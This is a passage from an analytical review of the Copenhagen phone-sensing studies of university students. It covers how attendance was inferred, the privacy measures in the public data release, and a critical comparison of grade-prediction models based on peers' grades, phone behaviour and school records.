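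Participants could not fully control their own data either. Stopczynski and colleagues point out that if one student's phone shows that three people met at a certain place, it reveals where the other two were and with whom, without any data from their phones. A student who turned off their phone's location sensor could therefore still be located through friends' phones. Students who left the study could have their own data deleted, but other students' phones had also recorded meetings with them, and the paper does not explain what happened to those records.

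### Working out who was in class

The university did not take attendance in its courses, and students did not have to go. Kassarnig, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues worked out who was there from the phones. They did not rely on the official list of rooms, because classes often moved between a lecture hall and a laboratory. Instead, they found each class by looking for a crowd of students who were taking the same course:

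1. They took the names of the students from the list of course grades and the class times from the course pages. They kept courses with the standard four-hour class and at least eight participants in the study.
2. They divided each class into sixteen periods of 15 minutes.
3. For each period, they used Bluetooth to link students on the course whose phones were near each other. They picked the student with the most links and treated that student and everyone linked to them as the main group.
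4. They took the median position of the phones in the main group as the location of the class, provided that it was on campus.
5. They counted a student as present in that period if the student belonged to the main group or was within 200 metres of it.
6. They counted the student as attending the class if this happened in at least three of the sixteen periods.

Suppose twelve participants are taking a physics course. At 10:15, student 47's phone is in Bluetooth contact with seven of the other participants' phones, more than any other phone in the group, and the median position of these eight phones is in building 306. Student 212's phone isn't in contact with student 47's but is 90 metres from that position, so the method marks student 212 as present. Student 305 is at home two kilometres away and counts as absent.

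The 200-metre limit is generous because satellite positioning works poorly indoors. To check the method, the researchers compared more than 26,000 estimated class locations with the official timetable. Over 75% were within 100 metres of the scheduled building and 90% within 200 metres. Some of the remaining mismatches were probably errors in the timetable, which missed some room changes.

This check shows that the method usually finds the class, but the researchers had no sign-in sheets or headcounts to test how often it is right about a student. A student in a canteen 150 metres away would count as present, and 45 minutes would be enough to count as attending a four-hour class. Changing the distance limit to anything between 5 and 500 metres made little difference to the results, which makes the findings more robust. But 500 metres can take in much of a campus, so the method may partly measure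 whether students came to the university that day.

### Attendance and grades

Attendance had a rank correlation of 0.255 with course grades, which Kassarnig, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues call weak. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the students match, here by attendance and by grade, and is 1 if they match exactly. In a related paper on behaviour and grades, Kassarnig and colleagues found a slightly stronger correlation of 0.294 between attendance and cumulative GPA. In the earlier StudentLife study, attendance showed no relation to final grades, perhaps because the study had fewer than 50 students.

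The relation between attendance and grades is clearest among students who were often absent. When the researchers divided students into five equal groups by attendance, 23% of exam results in the lowest group were fails, compared with under 4% in the highest. But the top two groups, who went to most of their classes, had almost the same grades. Attendance is therefore more useful for predicting who might fail than who will get a B or an A.

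Even so, a warning system that flagged the whole lowest group would mostly flag students who were going to pass, since the group passed 77% of their exams. The analysis of grades also excluded students who missed the exam. Some of them had probably stopped going to class too, and a university would particularly want to reach them.

A warning is useful only if it comes early. In the first week, attendance was already about ten percentage points lower among students who went on to get low grades in a course than among those who went on to get high ones. The low performers' attendance then fell by about 1.4 points a week, compared with 0.4 points for high performers, and by the end of the semester the gap was 24 points. These are averages over thousands of results, so one missed class in September is weak evidence about any one student.

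Students who texted each other had similar attendance. The correlation between a student's attendance and the average attendance of the participants they texted was 0.48, much higher than the correlation between attendance and grades. Some of this similarity could arise because groups of friends skip the same boring lecturer's classes, so the researchers subtracted the average attendance at each class, and the pattern remained. They could not tell whether friends persuade each other to go or diligent students become friends.

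For the same reason, the results do not show how much grades would rise if students went to more classes. A motivated student is likely to attend and to study at home, and both habits may improve the grade. Kassarnig, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of cause and effect.

### Phone use during class

The phones also recorded how much students used them in class. Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen, Asger Andersen, Kelton Minor and David Dreyer Lassen followed 470 of the students for two years with software that tracked when the screen was on. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *Using Your Smartphone in Class Does Not Affect Your Learning*, claimed more than the study found. According to the abstract, published in a notice by the researchers' own centre, SODAS (2020), students who used their phones more in class did get lower grades, but the association shrank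 in a stricter analysis.

That analysis used a fixed-effects model, which compares the same student's results across courses. Suppose a student spends 10 minutes of each statistics class on the phone and 30 minutes of each physics class. If phone use lowers grades, the student should do worse in physics than in statistics, after allowing for how hard each course is. Diligence, intelligence and family background can't explain the difference, because the same student took both courses. A comparison between students doesn't rule out such personal differences, since the heaviest phone users may already have been the least interested in the subject.

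The smaller association suggests that earlier studies overestimated the harm, but it doesn't rule out some harm. The fixed-effects model can't remove causes that differ between a student's courses. A student who can't follow a physics class may use the phone more for that reason, which would make the phone look more harmful than it is.

Bjerre-Nielsen later took part in a randomized trial, which avoids this problem. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, reports that the trial involved nearly 17,000 college students and that collecting phones at the start of class raised grades. Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025) gives the average gain as 0.086 standard deviations. If grades varied as much as in the Dhaka study of app use, that would be about 0.05 GPA points. Contrary to the Danish headline, phones in class do seem to lower grades,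 but by very little. Such a small effect makes in-class phone use a poor candidate for predicting which students will struggle.

### The 2019 data release

In December 2019, Sapiezynski and colleagues published four weeks of the interaction data, free for anyone to download. The files contain about 5.5 million Bluetooth records, 24,333 texts, 3,600 calls, 6,429 Facebook friendships and the gender of 788 students. They replaced names with numbers, but this does little to hide someone whose movements or friendships are distinctive, so they took several further steps:

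| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Left out location and Wi-Fi records | Home addresses are public by default in Denmark, so a phone's position at night could identify its owner |
| Left out Facebook activity | Facebook keeps its own copy indefinitely and could match the two |
| Replaced dates with seconds since the start | Outsiders can't easily match the records with dated events |
| Released only four weeks | A full year would show the holidays and so give away the dates |
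| Waited several years | Phone companies in the European Union could keep call records for only two years, so their copies should be gone |
| Removed the identities of outsiders | A code shows only that some unknown device was nearby |

Sapiezynski and colleagues write that it is "virtually impossible" to guarantee that nobody can be re-identified from such rich data without making the data useless for research. They also state that there is no reasonable likelihood of anyone being re-identified from the published files.

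Later work casts some doubt on the second statement. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, trained a neural network to recognize people by their pattern of contacts. The network turns a week of a person's interactions into a list of numbers, and is trained to make lists from the same person in different weeks more alike than lists from different people. An attacker who knows someone's contacts from one week can then search an anonymous dataset from another week for the nearest match. In Bluetooth data on more than 500 people, the nearest match was correct 26% of the time, compared with less than 0.2% for a random guess.

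The attack worked even though the two weeks didn't overlap, so removing the dates would not prevent it. But it requires a second record of the target's contacts, and few people would have one for a Danish student from those years. The risk to a typical participant is therefore much lower than 26%.

A former participant might need only an old phone bill to find themselves in the data. The release gives the length of each call to the second, and it contains so few calls that two or three lengths in the right order would usually be enough. They could then work out which ID numbers stood for the friends they had called, and see whom those friends had met, called and texted over the four weeks. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that the age of the data limits the harm, because the students have since left university and their friendships have changed.

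The released files contain no grades, personality scores or attendance records. Danish law prevented the researchers from publishing the grades, but Kassarnig, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues offered other researchers access under conditions set by the Data Protection Agency. Anyone can study the students' networks, but outsiders must be granted access to the grades before they can check the predictions.

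## Copenhagen: sorting 538 students into low, middle and high performers

The Copenhagen team had students' grades, which are not in the public files. Kassarnig and colleagues used them to compare how strongly different parts of a student's life are associated with academic performance. Earlier researchers had mostly studied one kind of behaviour at a time, often in small groups. This study covered personality scores, attendance, Facebook activity and two years of contacts with one another for the same 538 undergraduates.

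The team measured performance by each student's cumulative GPA. Danish marks run from −3 to 12, so they converted each student's weighted average to a scale from 0 to 4, counting negative averages as 0. They left out anyone who had taken fewer than three courses. The mean was 2.5, with a longer tail of weak students than of strong ones. They split the students into three equal tiers of about 179, so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Because the low tier is the bottom third, it probably includes many students who passed most of their exams.

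### Forty features in four sets

Kassarnig and colleagues built four sets of features, so that they could see how well each kind of information worked alone:

| Set | Contents | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Questionnaire scores for the "Big Five" traits (neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness), self-esteem, life satisfaction, sense of control over one's life, positive and negative mood, loneliness, stress, depression and three measures of narcissism | 16 |
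| Individual | The personality scores plus class attendance, Facebook posts per week, gender and study year | 20 |
| Network | Number of peers, peers' mean GPA, share of peers who are low performers and share who are high performers, each calculated in five networks | 20 |
| Combined | The individual and network features together | 40 |

The five networks came from texts, calls, proximity, Facebook friendships and Facebook interactions. The attendance figures came from phone locations and Bluetooth. The team excluded meetings during class time from the proximity network, because otherwise any two students who attended the same lectures would have counted as peers. They tried several measures of how central a student was in a network and kept degree centrality, the number of peers, because it correlated most strongly with grades.

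Fifteen of the 20 network features are calculated from other students' grades. The other five only count the student's peers.

### How linear discriminant analysis chooses a tier

The team used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which compares each student with the average member of each tier. As an invented example, suppose the only feature is the mean GPA of the people a student texts, and it averages 2.3 in the low tier, 2.5 in the middle tier and 2.7 in the high tier, with the same spread in each. LDA puts each student in the tier with the nearest average, so the dividing lines fall at 2.4 and 2.6. A student whose contacts have a mean GPA of 2.35 goes into the low tier.

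With many features, LDA gives the student a score for each tier k:

$$\delta_k(x)=x^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\ln \pi_k$$

Here x is the list of the student's feature values and μₖ is the list of their averages in tier k. The matrix Σ contains measures of how much each feature varies within a tier and how closely the features vary together. The last term adjusts for tier size, which makes no difference here because πₖ is one third for every tier. The student goes into the tier with the highest score.

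Multiplying by the inverse of Σ puts features with different units on a common scale. It also limits double counting. A student probably texts many of the people they call, so the grades of these two groups of peers provide much of the same information, and LDA reduces their combined weight.

Each score is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant. LDA therefore can't learn a rule such as "having many friends helps only if the friends have good grades" unless the researcher adds a feature for it. Kassarnig and colleagues say one reason for using machine learning is that it can model complex interactions, but the model they chose doesn't fit interactions.

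The researchers tested the model with ten-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times with the students divided differently each time. In each round, they trained the model on about 484 students and tested it on the other 54. Averaging over the 100 runs removes most of the luck in how the students were divided, but not the luck in which 538 students the study included. If the students were independent of one another, the 95% margin of error around the best accuracy would be about plus or minus four percentage points. Links between the students probably make it wider.

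The article does not explain how the team combined cross-validation with bootstrapping. To make their results more stable, they drew 100 bootstrap samples, each made by picking 538 times at random from the list of students and allowing repeats. If they cross-validated within each sample, nearly 60% of the test entries would have had an exact copy in the training set, which would have raised the accuracy. This problem does not arise if they cross-validated the original list.

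### About 311 students in the right tier

All four sets of features beat guessing:

| Features | Accuracy | Students placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 33.3% | 179 |
| Personality | about 42% | about 228 |
| Individual | about 48% | about 256 |
| Network | about 52% | about 281 |
| Combined | 57.9% | about 311 |

With all 40 features, the model placed about 132 more students in the correct tier than guessing would, but it still misplaced about 227. Individual features alone raised accuracy 14 points above the baseline and network features alone raised it 19, but together they raised it only about 25, so the two sets must contain some of the same information. A diligent student may attend class, score high on conscientiousness and have diligent friends, and once the model includes two of these facts, the third adds less.

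The network and individual feature sets differ by about five percentage points, or 26 students. In a sample of this size, chance could produce a difference close to that. The evidence that network features predict better than individual ones is therefore weaker than the evidence that both predict better than guessing.

*Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics* (Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues, 2021) later reported a lower score for the same population, with a balanced accuracy of 43%. It used behavioural and personality data that again included the mean GPA of a student's contacts, but its list of features was different and its tiers were unequal.

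### Why the middle tier is hardest

The combined model did better on low and high performers than on middle performers. In the published article, Kassarnig and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.649 for the low tier and 0.626 for the high tier. Their final preprint gives the same score for the high tier but 0.632 for the low tier, a difference of about three students. They show the middle tier's score only as a point on a chart, below the other two.

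The missing F1 score for the middle tier can be estimated by assuming that the model put equal numbers of students in each tier. Precision and recall would then be equal within each tier, and the three F1 scores would average 0.579, the same as the accuracy. That gives the middle tier an F1 score of about 0.46 to 0.48. On the same assumption, and using the lower of the two published figures, the model would correctly identify about 113 of the 179 low performers, miss 66, and wrongly flag 66 other students.

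Middle performers are hard to classify because the model can put them in the wrong tier by rating them either too high or too low, whereas a low performer rated too low still lands in the low tier. The middle tier is also narrow. In a bell-shaped distribution, the middle third of students spans less than one standard deviation, while each outer third extends to the end of the scale.

A hypothetical model could give each student a single score that has a correlation of 0.69 with GPA, then split the scores into thirds. If scores and GPA both followed a bell curve, the model would place 58% of students correctly, including 65% of low performers and 65% of high performers, but only 44% of middle performers. It would class about 7% of low performers as high. These figures are close to the real results, so the low accuracy for middle performers is not evidence that average students have unusually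 unpredictable lives.

A university could also get a better-looking result by asking only whether a student is in the bottom third. That task has one boundary instead of two, so a model with the same information would have a higher accuracy. The baseline would be higher too, since labelling nobody as a low performer would be right two times out of three.

### Texts and calls: whose grades match

Students' own GPAs had a positive correlation with their peers' mean GPAs in every network:

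| Network | Rank correlation with peers' mean GPA |
|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.432 |
| Phone calls | 0.415 |
| Interactions on Facebook | 0.323 |
| Friendships on Facebook | 0.300 |
| Bluetooth proximity outside class | 0.299 |

Kassarnig and colleagues suggest that texts and calls predict performance best because they take effort and so indicate close relationships. Their attendance study linked two students after a single text message. That is a low threshold, but even one text requires a reason to write, whereas a Bluetooth contact may mean only that two people use the same canteen.

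Students in each tier exchanged the largest share of their text messages with others in the same tier. The trend was clearest for GPAs between 2 and 3, the range that included most of the students.

A correlation of 0.43 is fairly strong for social data, but squaring it gives 0.19, so the grades of a student's texting peers account for only about a fifth of the variation in how students rank. Kassarnig and colleagues write that a student's performance "can be accurately inferred from the achievements of their peers". That claim is too strong, because predictions from these features put nearly half of the students in the wrong tier.

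The team also tested each feature separately with an F-test, which compares how much a feature's average differs between tiers with how much the feature varies within them. The mean GPA of texting and calling peers, and the share of those peers who were low performers, separated the tiers best. Network features made up half of the 40 tested and more than half of those that passed a strict significance threshold. Because the F-test assumes that students are independent of each other, and friends are not, the team treated the ranking as a guide. They checked the result for texts and calls with a permutation test, which compares the real data with randomly shuffled data.

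### Proximity: how many people are nearby

The channels ranked in a different order for the number of peers. Students with more peers tended to have higher grades in all five networks, but Kassarnig and colleagues called the effect strong only in the proximity network. In StudentLife, too, students whose phones detected more Bluetooth devices had higher cumulative GPAs.

The team think that students who spend time near each other exchange more information, but they concede that people can be close together without talking. The number of proximity peers may also partly measure time on campus, since a student who stays there to study will pass more participants than one who goes straight home. The count also depends on who joined the study. First-year students took part at a higher rate than older ones, so an older student with just as many friends could easily have fewer peers in the data.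 LDA can adjust for study year when it combines the features, but a simple correlation does not.

### Attendance, personality and Facebook posts

Attendance was the most informative individual feature. Its correlation with cumulative GPA was 0.294, almost exactly the same as the correlation for the average grade of the people around the student outside class. Among the 16 personality scores, only conscientiousness and self-esteem passed the significance threshold, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.3. The team cite the psychologist Walter Mischel's view that correlations between personality traits and behaviour can't get much higher than this.

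Personality may rank below peers' grades partly because of how the researchers measured them. Peers' grades come from university records, while conscientiousness comes from a questionnaire that students filled in to get a phone. Random errors in a measurement weaken its correlation with anything else, so a trait that matters a great deal can still rank low if the data are poor.

The team measured Facebook activity by counting posts such as status updates and photo uploads. For each semester, they divided students into three equal groups by activity and compared the groups' grades. The least active group had the best grades on average, and the differences between all three groups were statistically significant. Each student could appear up to four times, once per semester, so the evidence is weaker than if every data point came from a different student.

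Most students posted fewer than three times in a typical week. Kassarnig and colleagues could not see private messages or time spent scrolling and reading, which is probably most of what people did on the site. Their result therefore covers only how often students posted, and does not show that time on Facebook lowered grades. Students who were already bored or struggling may have posted more.

### The model needs other students' transcripts

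The strongest features require looking up the grades of a student's friends. Kassarnig and colleagues acknowledge that attendance would be the most important feature without information on anyone's grades. They do not report the model's accuracy with the counts of peers but without the peers' grades, so readers cannot tell how much the contact records contribute on their own.

The individual set gives some idea of how well phone data can predict performance without transcripts. Personality scores, which need only a questionnaire, reached about 42% accuracy. Adding attendance, Facebook posts, gender and study year raised that by 5.2 points, or about 28 more students classified correctly, but gender and study year don't come from phones or Facebook. The larger gain came from using contact records to identify which students' transcripts to use.

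It is hard to think of anyone who would need such a model. A phone company knows who calls whom but doesn't have the grades. A university that can look up the grades of a student's friends can also look up the student's own, and past grades are usually the best predictor of future ones. A later comparison of these students' phone data with their school grades tested this. New students have no university grades yet, but most of their friends are probably new students too and don't have any either.

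Kassarnig and colleagues think their model may have gained about as much over its baseline as an earlier one by Vandamme and colleagues because friends' grades stood in for a student's own record. The earlier model used past grades and nearly ten times as many features. In a blog post about the study, Kassarnig and colleagues call it "quite remarkable" that they did so well without any information on past performance. They lacked that information only for the student whose grades they were predicting. Their model had plenty of information about other people's performance, much of it from the same exams.

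That overlap in time is a separate problem, because the peers' GPAs cover the same period as the GPA the model is meant to predict. Suppose two friends take the same physics course and both get low marks because the exam is unusually hard. One friend's low mark then helps the model "predict" the other's, although neither mark existed before the exam. If the two had also handed in a joint graded project, the feature could even include the same mark as the target.

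A university could avoid the overlap by using only grades that peers earned before the term began. Kassarnig and colleagues did not test this version. It would lose any accuracy that comes from shared exams, but the size of that loss is unknown.

Kassarnig and colleagues aimed to compare features, and they do not present the model as an early-warning system. They mention that sorting students by current behaviour could help to find those who need support, but they warn readers about the double use of GPA. The 57.9% therefore measures how well the features describe grades that students had already earned. Later researchers have made timing part of the task. Zhang and colleagues, for example, try to predict early whether a student's GPA at the end of term will fall below 3.2.

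### Why the data can't separate friendship from influence

The Copenhagen analysis can't show whether friends' grades match because of homophily, peer effects or shared circumstances. It compares each student's single cumulative GPA with the average GPA of their peers, so it can't show whether their grades became similar before or after they met. Two students who text each other and both have a GPA of 2.1 may have been weak students before they met, or one may have lowered the other's grades.

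The team had grades for separate terms and could have tracked them over time. This would have helped a little, but Shalizi and Thomas showed that a friend's earlier grades can predict a student's later ones even if neither student influences the other.

Call logs show who phoned whom, and researchers have used this kind of direction to try to detect influence, but a statistical association can be stronger in one direction even without influence. They reasoned that if Ian regards Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't regard Ian as one, Joey should affect Ian more than Ian affects Joey, so a stronger association in that direction would indicate influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody and still found a stronger association in one direction, because the people named as friends differed from the people who named them.

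*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes another problem, environmental confounding, which arises because connected people tend to be exposed to the same things. Students in the Copenhagen study belonged to 24 study programmes, which may well differ in how strictly they grade. Suppose that half of the students are on a programme with a mean GPA of 2.3 and half on one with a mean of 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each. If students choose many friends at random within their own programme, their GPAs will have a correlation of about 0.3 with their friends' average GPA. That is as high as the correlation observed for proximity, and it would arise even if students did not influence each other or prefer similar friends.

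The study programme is not among the 40 features, so the published results do not show how much of the similarity it explains. A university could check this without phone data by predicting each student's grade as the average for their programme and counting how many students this places in the right tier. That would be a natural baseline for the network model.

Choice of friends alone can also produce the similarity. Smirnov and Thurner, who followed the students in Moscow, built a simple model in which every student's GPA stays fixed and potential replacements for their friends are picked at random. Students always accept a replacement whose GPA is closer to their own, and accept one whose GPA is further away 55% to 61% of the time. This mild preference was enough to reproduce the growth in similarity they had observed. At the university, the correlation between the GPAs of linked final-year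 students rose from 0.12 to 0.21 over their studies.

The Copenhagen correlations look higher, but they compare each student with the average of several peers, which evens out differences between individual friends. If the correlation were 0.2 between any two linked students, and also between any two friends of the same student, the correlation between a student and the average of five friends would be about 0.33. Students in Moscow and Copenhagen may therefore have resembled their friends to a similar degree.

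Burstein, Kenter and Shi (2018), in *Leveraging local network communities to predict academic performance*, built influence into their model from the start by treating academic success as something that spreads between students. They studied 103 students on an introductory statistics course and identified for each a "learning community" of the peers most likely to affect that student's result. A model with these communities was 68 times more likely to be correct than models based on centrality. This agrees with the Danish finding that who a student's peers are matters more than how many there are. But the better fit does not show that success spreads, since the communities would also improve the fit if students had chosen peers similar to themselves.

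Kassarnig and colleagues make no causal claim in their article, and in the blog post they write that the choice between selection and influence "remains an open question". But the next heading in the post is "Social environment strongly influences academic success", which their data do not support.

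## Copenhagen: phone data compared with school grades

The model that sorted 538 Danish students into three tiers used their friends' grades but not their own school results. Four of the six researchers who built it later obtained those results for 521 participants in the phone study from Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. In 2021, the four (Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues) published a comparison of the phone data with information available before the students enrolled.

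### Two sets of data on the same students

The researchers uploaded parts of the phone data to Statistics Denmark's secure servers and matched them there with anonymized register records, according to DTU Compute, the university department where one of them works. This gave them two descriptions of each student:

| Administrative data, from before enrolment | Behaviour and personality data, from the university years |
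|---|---|
| Age, gender and immigration background | Class attendance and time on campus |
| Parents' education, income and wealth | Phone use during class |
| High school GPA | Number of contacts and their mean GPA |
| High school grades in mathematics and language | Big Five traits, ambition and belief in one's own abilities |
| Middle school grades in mathematics and language | Alcohol consumption and physical activity |
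| | Students' ratings of their own past and current academic performance |

The second set included some information about grades, namely the grades of each student's contacts and the student's own opinion of how well they had done.

The target was cumulative GPA in June 2015. The low tier was the bottom 20% of students, the middle tier the next 60% and the high tier the top 20%. The researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a student's features into a probability for each tier. In its usual form for several groups, the probability of tier k is

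$$P(k \mid x)=\frac{e^{\,b_k+w_k^{T}x}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,b_j+w_j^{T}x}}$$

where x is the list of the student's feature values, wₖ the list of weights for tier k, and bₖ a constant. The fitting procedure penalized the squares of the weights. This shrinks them, but unlike the lasso it rarely makes any of them exactly zero, so the researchers selected the most useful features in a separate step.

The researchers trained each model on 75% of the students and tested it on the other 25%, about 130 people. Only about 26 of those would be low performers, so the score could change noticeably depending on which students were drawn. To account for this, they repeated the process 1,000 times with different random splits. They chose the number of features and the size of the penalties using only the training students, so tuning did not inflate the test scores.

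The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, which gives the three tiers equal weight. The University of Copenhagen's *Big Brother isn’t always as clever as we think* and the article from DTU Compute both wrongly describe the result as the share of cases the model got right. Labelling every student "middle" would be right 60% of the time, so a model that was right in 58% of cases would do worse than that.

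### 43% against 58%

Behaviour and personality data gave a balanced accuracy of 43%, ten percentage points above guessing. Administrative data gave 58%. A model can score 43% while missing most low performers, for example by correctly identifying 20% of low performers, 85% of middle performers and 25% of high performers.

Combining the two sets gave no detectable gain over administrative data alone (p = 0.910). If the two models were equally good, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise about 91% of the time. The test accounted for the 1,000 splits reusing the same students. Even so, a study of 521 people could easily miss an improvement of a point or two. Extra features also make a model more likely to fit random patterns in the training data, which can cancel out a small real benefit.

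Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues then compared a model that used only past grades with one that used all the other features, including family background, phone data and personality. The model based on past grades was 18 points better.

A further analysis added information in the order in which it became available during a student's life. The researchers describe the two later steps as gains of about ten points each, which implies roughly these scores:

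| Information included | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Family background up to age 14 | about 38% |
| Also middle school grades and family background up to age 18 | about 48% |
| All data from before enrolment, including high school grades | 58% |

Family background alone predicted university grades barely better than guessing and less accurately than the phone and personality data. Adding middle school grades made the predictions more accurate than those based on two years of data collected at university.

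The paper also reports that 68.6% of students with a middling high school GPA ended up in the middle tier at university. That is only about 9 percentage points more than would be expected if school and university grades were unrelated, since the middle tier contains 60% of all students.

School and university grades are more closely linked than a gain of 8.6 points suggests. If both sets of grades follow a bell curve and "middling" means the middle 60% at school too, a correlation of about 0.62 would produce the 68.6%. A university that ranked its students by school GPA and cut the list at 20% and 80% would have a balanced accuracy of about 57%, almost the same as the full administrative model. It would find about 53 of the 104 students in the bottom tier. School grades are the better predictor here, but they are far from reliable for finding students who will struggle, and on their own they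 can't show that a good school pupil has started to do badly.

### The phone data had the advantage of timing

The phone data came from the same years as the grades. In their attendance study, Kassarnig and colleagues report that over 60% of the students had enrolled in 2013, when the main recording began. For those students, the June 2015 GPA covered only the two years of phone data. The attendance feature measured whether they went to the classes whose exams counted toward the GPA being predicted, and their contacts' GPAs overlapped with that GPA, as in the earlier model.

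The administrative data all dated from before the students started university, so a model that used them was making a forecast, at least two years ahead for students in their second year. A model that used the phone data scored 15 points lower, even though it was mostly describing a period that had already ended.

An early-warning system would have less phone data than this, because it has to make its predictions before the exams. The baseline would also be harder to beat, because after one term a university also has its students' university grades, which the administrative data here did not include.

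The researchers put the phone data at one disadvantage by reducing them to a few summary measures for each student. An average over two years can't show that a student stopped coming to class last month.

### Why the earlier model scored 57.9%

Two studies of nearly the same students gave very different scores for phone data. The earlier model's 57.9% also happens to match the 58% for school records in the 2021 study, but the two figures are not comparable:

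| | Earlier study | 2021 study, behaviour and personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' grades | Mean GPA and shares of low and high performers, in five networks | Mean GPA only, from calls, texts and meetings |
| Facebook | Posts, friendships and interactions | None |
| Gender | Included | Counted as administrative data |
| Method | Linear discriminant analysis, trained on 90% of students | Logistic regression with feature selection, trained on 75% |
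| Tiers | Equal thirds | 20%, 60% and 20% |
| Measure | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |

The change of measure can't explain the gap by itself. When all tiers are the same size, accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal, so the earlier model's balanced accuracy was also 57.9%.

Unequal tiers could explain part of the 15-point difference. When one tier contains 60% of the students, a model that assigns each student to the most probable tier will often choose that one and miss many students in the outer tiers. A hypothetical score with a correlation of 0.69 with GPA would match the earlier model's accuracy in equal thirds. If that score were used to assign each student to the most probable of the 2021 tiers, its balanced accuracy would be about 54%, which accounts for perhaps four of the 15 points.

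Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues write that their results are robust to using equal tiers, but the paper doesn't give the scores. If they mean that school records still predict grades better than phone data by a similar margin, the low score for phone data must come mainly from the features or the testing.

The difference in features is the most likely explanation for the earlier model's higher score. That model had 15 features calculated from peers' grades, while the 2021 model's published feature table lists only one, the mean GPA of contacts. Bootstrapping may also have inflated the earlier score. Testing the old features with the 2021 procedure would show how much each difference matters, but neither paper includes that test.

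### Judging privacy costs against the best alternative

Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues accept that blurring or cutting a dataset to protect the people in it generally makes predictions from it worse, a trade-off that people who work on data protection often assume. But they point out that a different dataset on the same people may predict better and reveal less, so an organization need not choose between collecting intrusive data and knowing nothing.

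They take their rule from prediction contests, in which a new model has to beat the best existing one. The phone and personality data predicted grades ten points better than guessing, which a university might think justified some intrusion. But they did 15 points worse than school records, which the university could use instead, and adding them to those records made no measurable improvement. Students lose the same amount of privacy in all three comparisons, so whether the intrusion seems worthwhile depends on the baseline.

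Sune Lehmann, one of the researchers, compares the problem to predicting how fast someone will run 100 metres. Blood samples and strength tests would help, he told the University of Copenhagen, but the runner's previous times would probably help more.

The argument applies only to questions for which such a record exists. Lehmann also told DTU Compute that a school average might be a poor guide to other outcomes. Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen gives credit card fraud as an example where monitoring does work. A university that wanted to detect loneliness or illness would need to make a separate comparison, because school grades might not predict these better than phone data does.

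### Are school records really the less harmful choice?

The administrative data in the study were also sensitive. They included parents' income and wealth and the family's immigration background, so they described parents who had never joined the phone study. Many people would rather share a week of Bluetooth contacts than their parents' finances. The researchers did not measure privacy, and they call the administrative data only "arguably" less invasive than the phone data.

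But a university could probably leave out the family data. Family data alone predicted grades barely better than guessing, and past grades without the family data appear to have done about as well as the whole administrative set. Universities commonly receive school grades with a student's application, and can use them without the data about other people that a contact network requires.

A harder objection is that school grades may carry old disadvantages into university. Some Danish pupils get low grades even though their academic level is good, according to Hjorth-Trolle, Breinholt and Henriksen, in *Some students receive low grades despite having a strong academic performance*. A predictor that relied on those grades would underestimate such students. Its accuracy could still be high if university teachers made the same mistakes, because biased school grades would then predict biased university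 grades.

How much this matters depends on what the university does with the prediction. If a school underrated a student, offering them extra tutoring wastes some tutoring, but refusing them a place does real damage. Phone data would not solve the problem either. Students with a long commute or an evening job may spend less time on campus, and using friends' grades in the prediction penalizes students for their choice of friends. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues argue that simple models at least make such effects easier to see, since anyone can inspect the weight given to school grades.

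Better features might also have made the phone data more useful. The researchers concede that results from such data are sensitive to choices about cleaning and methods. They used few behavioural features, and did not include trends and turning points like those the StudentLife team calculated. However, about 390 students are not many for training a model with more features.

The study looked carefully, with good data, and found no extra information about grades in phone data, though this does not prove that none exists. The result seems enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to collect more data.

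All the students attended one technical university, and the researchers acknowledge that they varied little in age and background. Nearly all would have gone through a school system whose grades Statistics Denmark had on record. At a college with many older students or students from abroad, earlier grades may be missing or hard to compare, so newer data could be more useful.

### Later tests with course software and campus apps

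A much larger American study supports this last point, although it used clicks in course software instead of phone data. In *Is Big Data Better?*, Bird, Castleman and colleagues studied 226,784 students at Virginia's 23 community colleges between 2019 and 2021. They predicted whether a student would earn at least a C in a course from college records, software activity, or both. The software activity came from the first quarter of that course and from the student's other courses. They trained the models on earlier terms and tested them on spring 2021.

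They report the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that flags struggling students, this is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen struggling student a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Students | College records | Software activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 0.855 | 0.779 | 0.872 |
| New | 0.728 | 0.775 | 0.825 |

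Adding the software data led to about 15 more correct predictions per 1,000 for returning students and about 83 more for new students. The colleges had no earlier grades for new students, so those students' records mostly described the course and how many classes they were taking. This is consistent with the Danish result, because the Danish researchers knew everyone's school grades. Together, the results suggest that behavioural data are most useful when the academic record contains little information.

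Even these models missed many of the students a college would want to help, identifying between 50.5% and 62.1% of those who went on to get a D, fail or withdraw. Kelli Bird told EdSurge (2022), an education news site, that colleges can predict performance fairly well but have a lot to do before predictions improve results.

Software clicks don't show who a student's friends are. Matz, Bukow and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing social data in *Using machine learning to predict student retention from socio-demographic characteristics*. They had records from 50,095 students at four American institutions, one of them a group of 16 community colleges. The students used a campus app for messages, friendships and events. The researchers predicted dropout from first-term app data and institutional records that included GPA.

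Adding the app data to the records raised the AUC of their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, at every institution. The gain shrank as the institutions got larger, from 0.17 at the smallest (476 students) to 0.10, 0.05 and then 0.02 at the largest (45,062 students). Perhaps the app mattered less in the mixed group of community colleges, but chance could also explain part of the large gain at the smallest institution.

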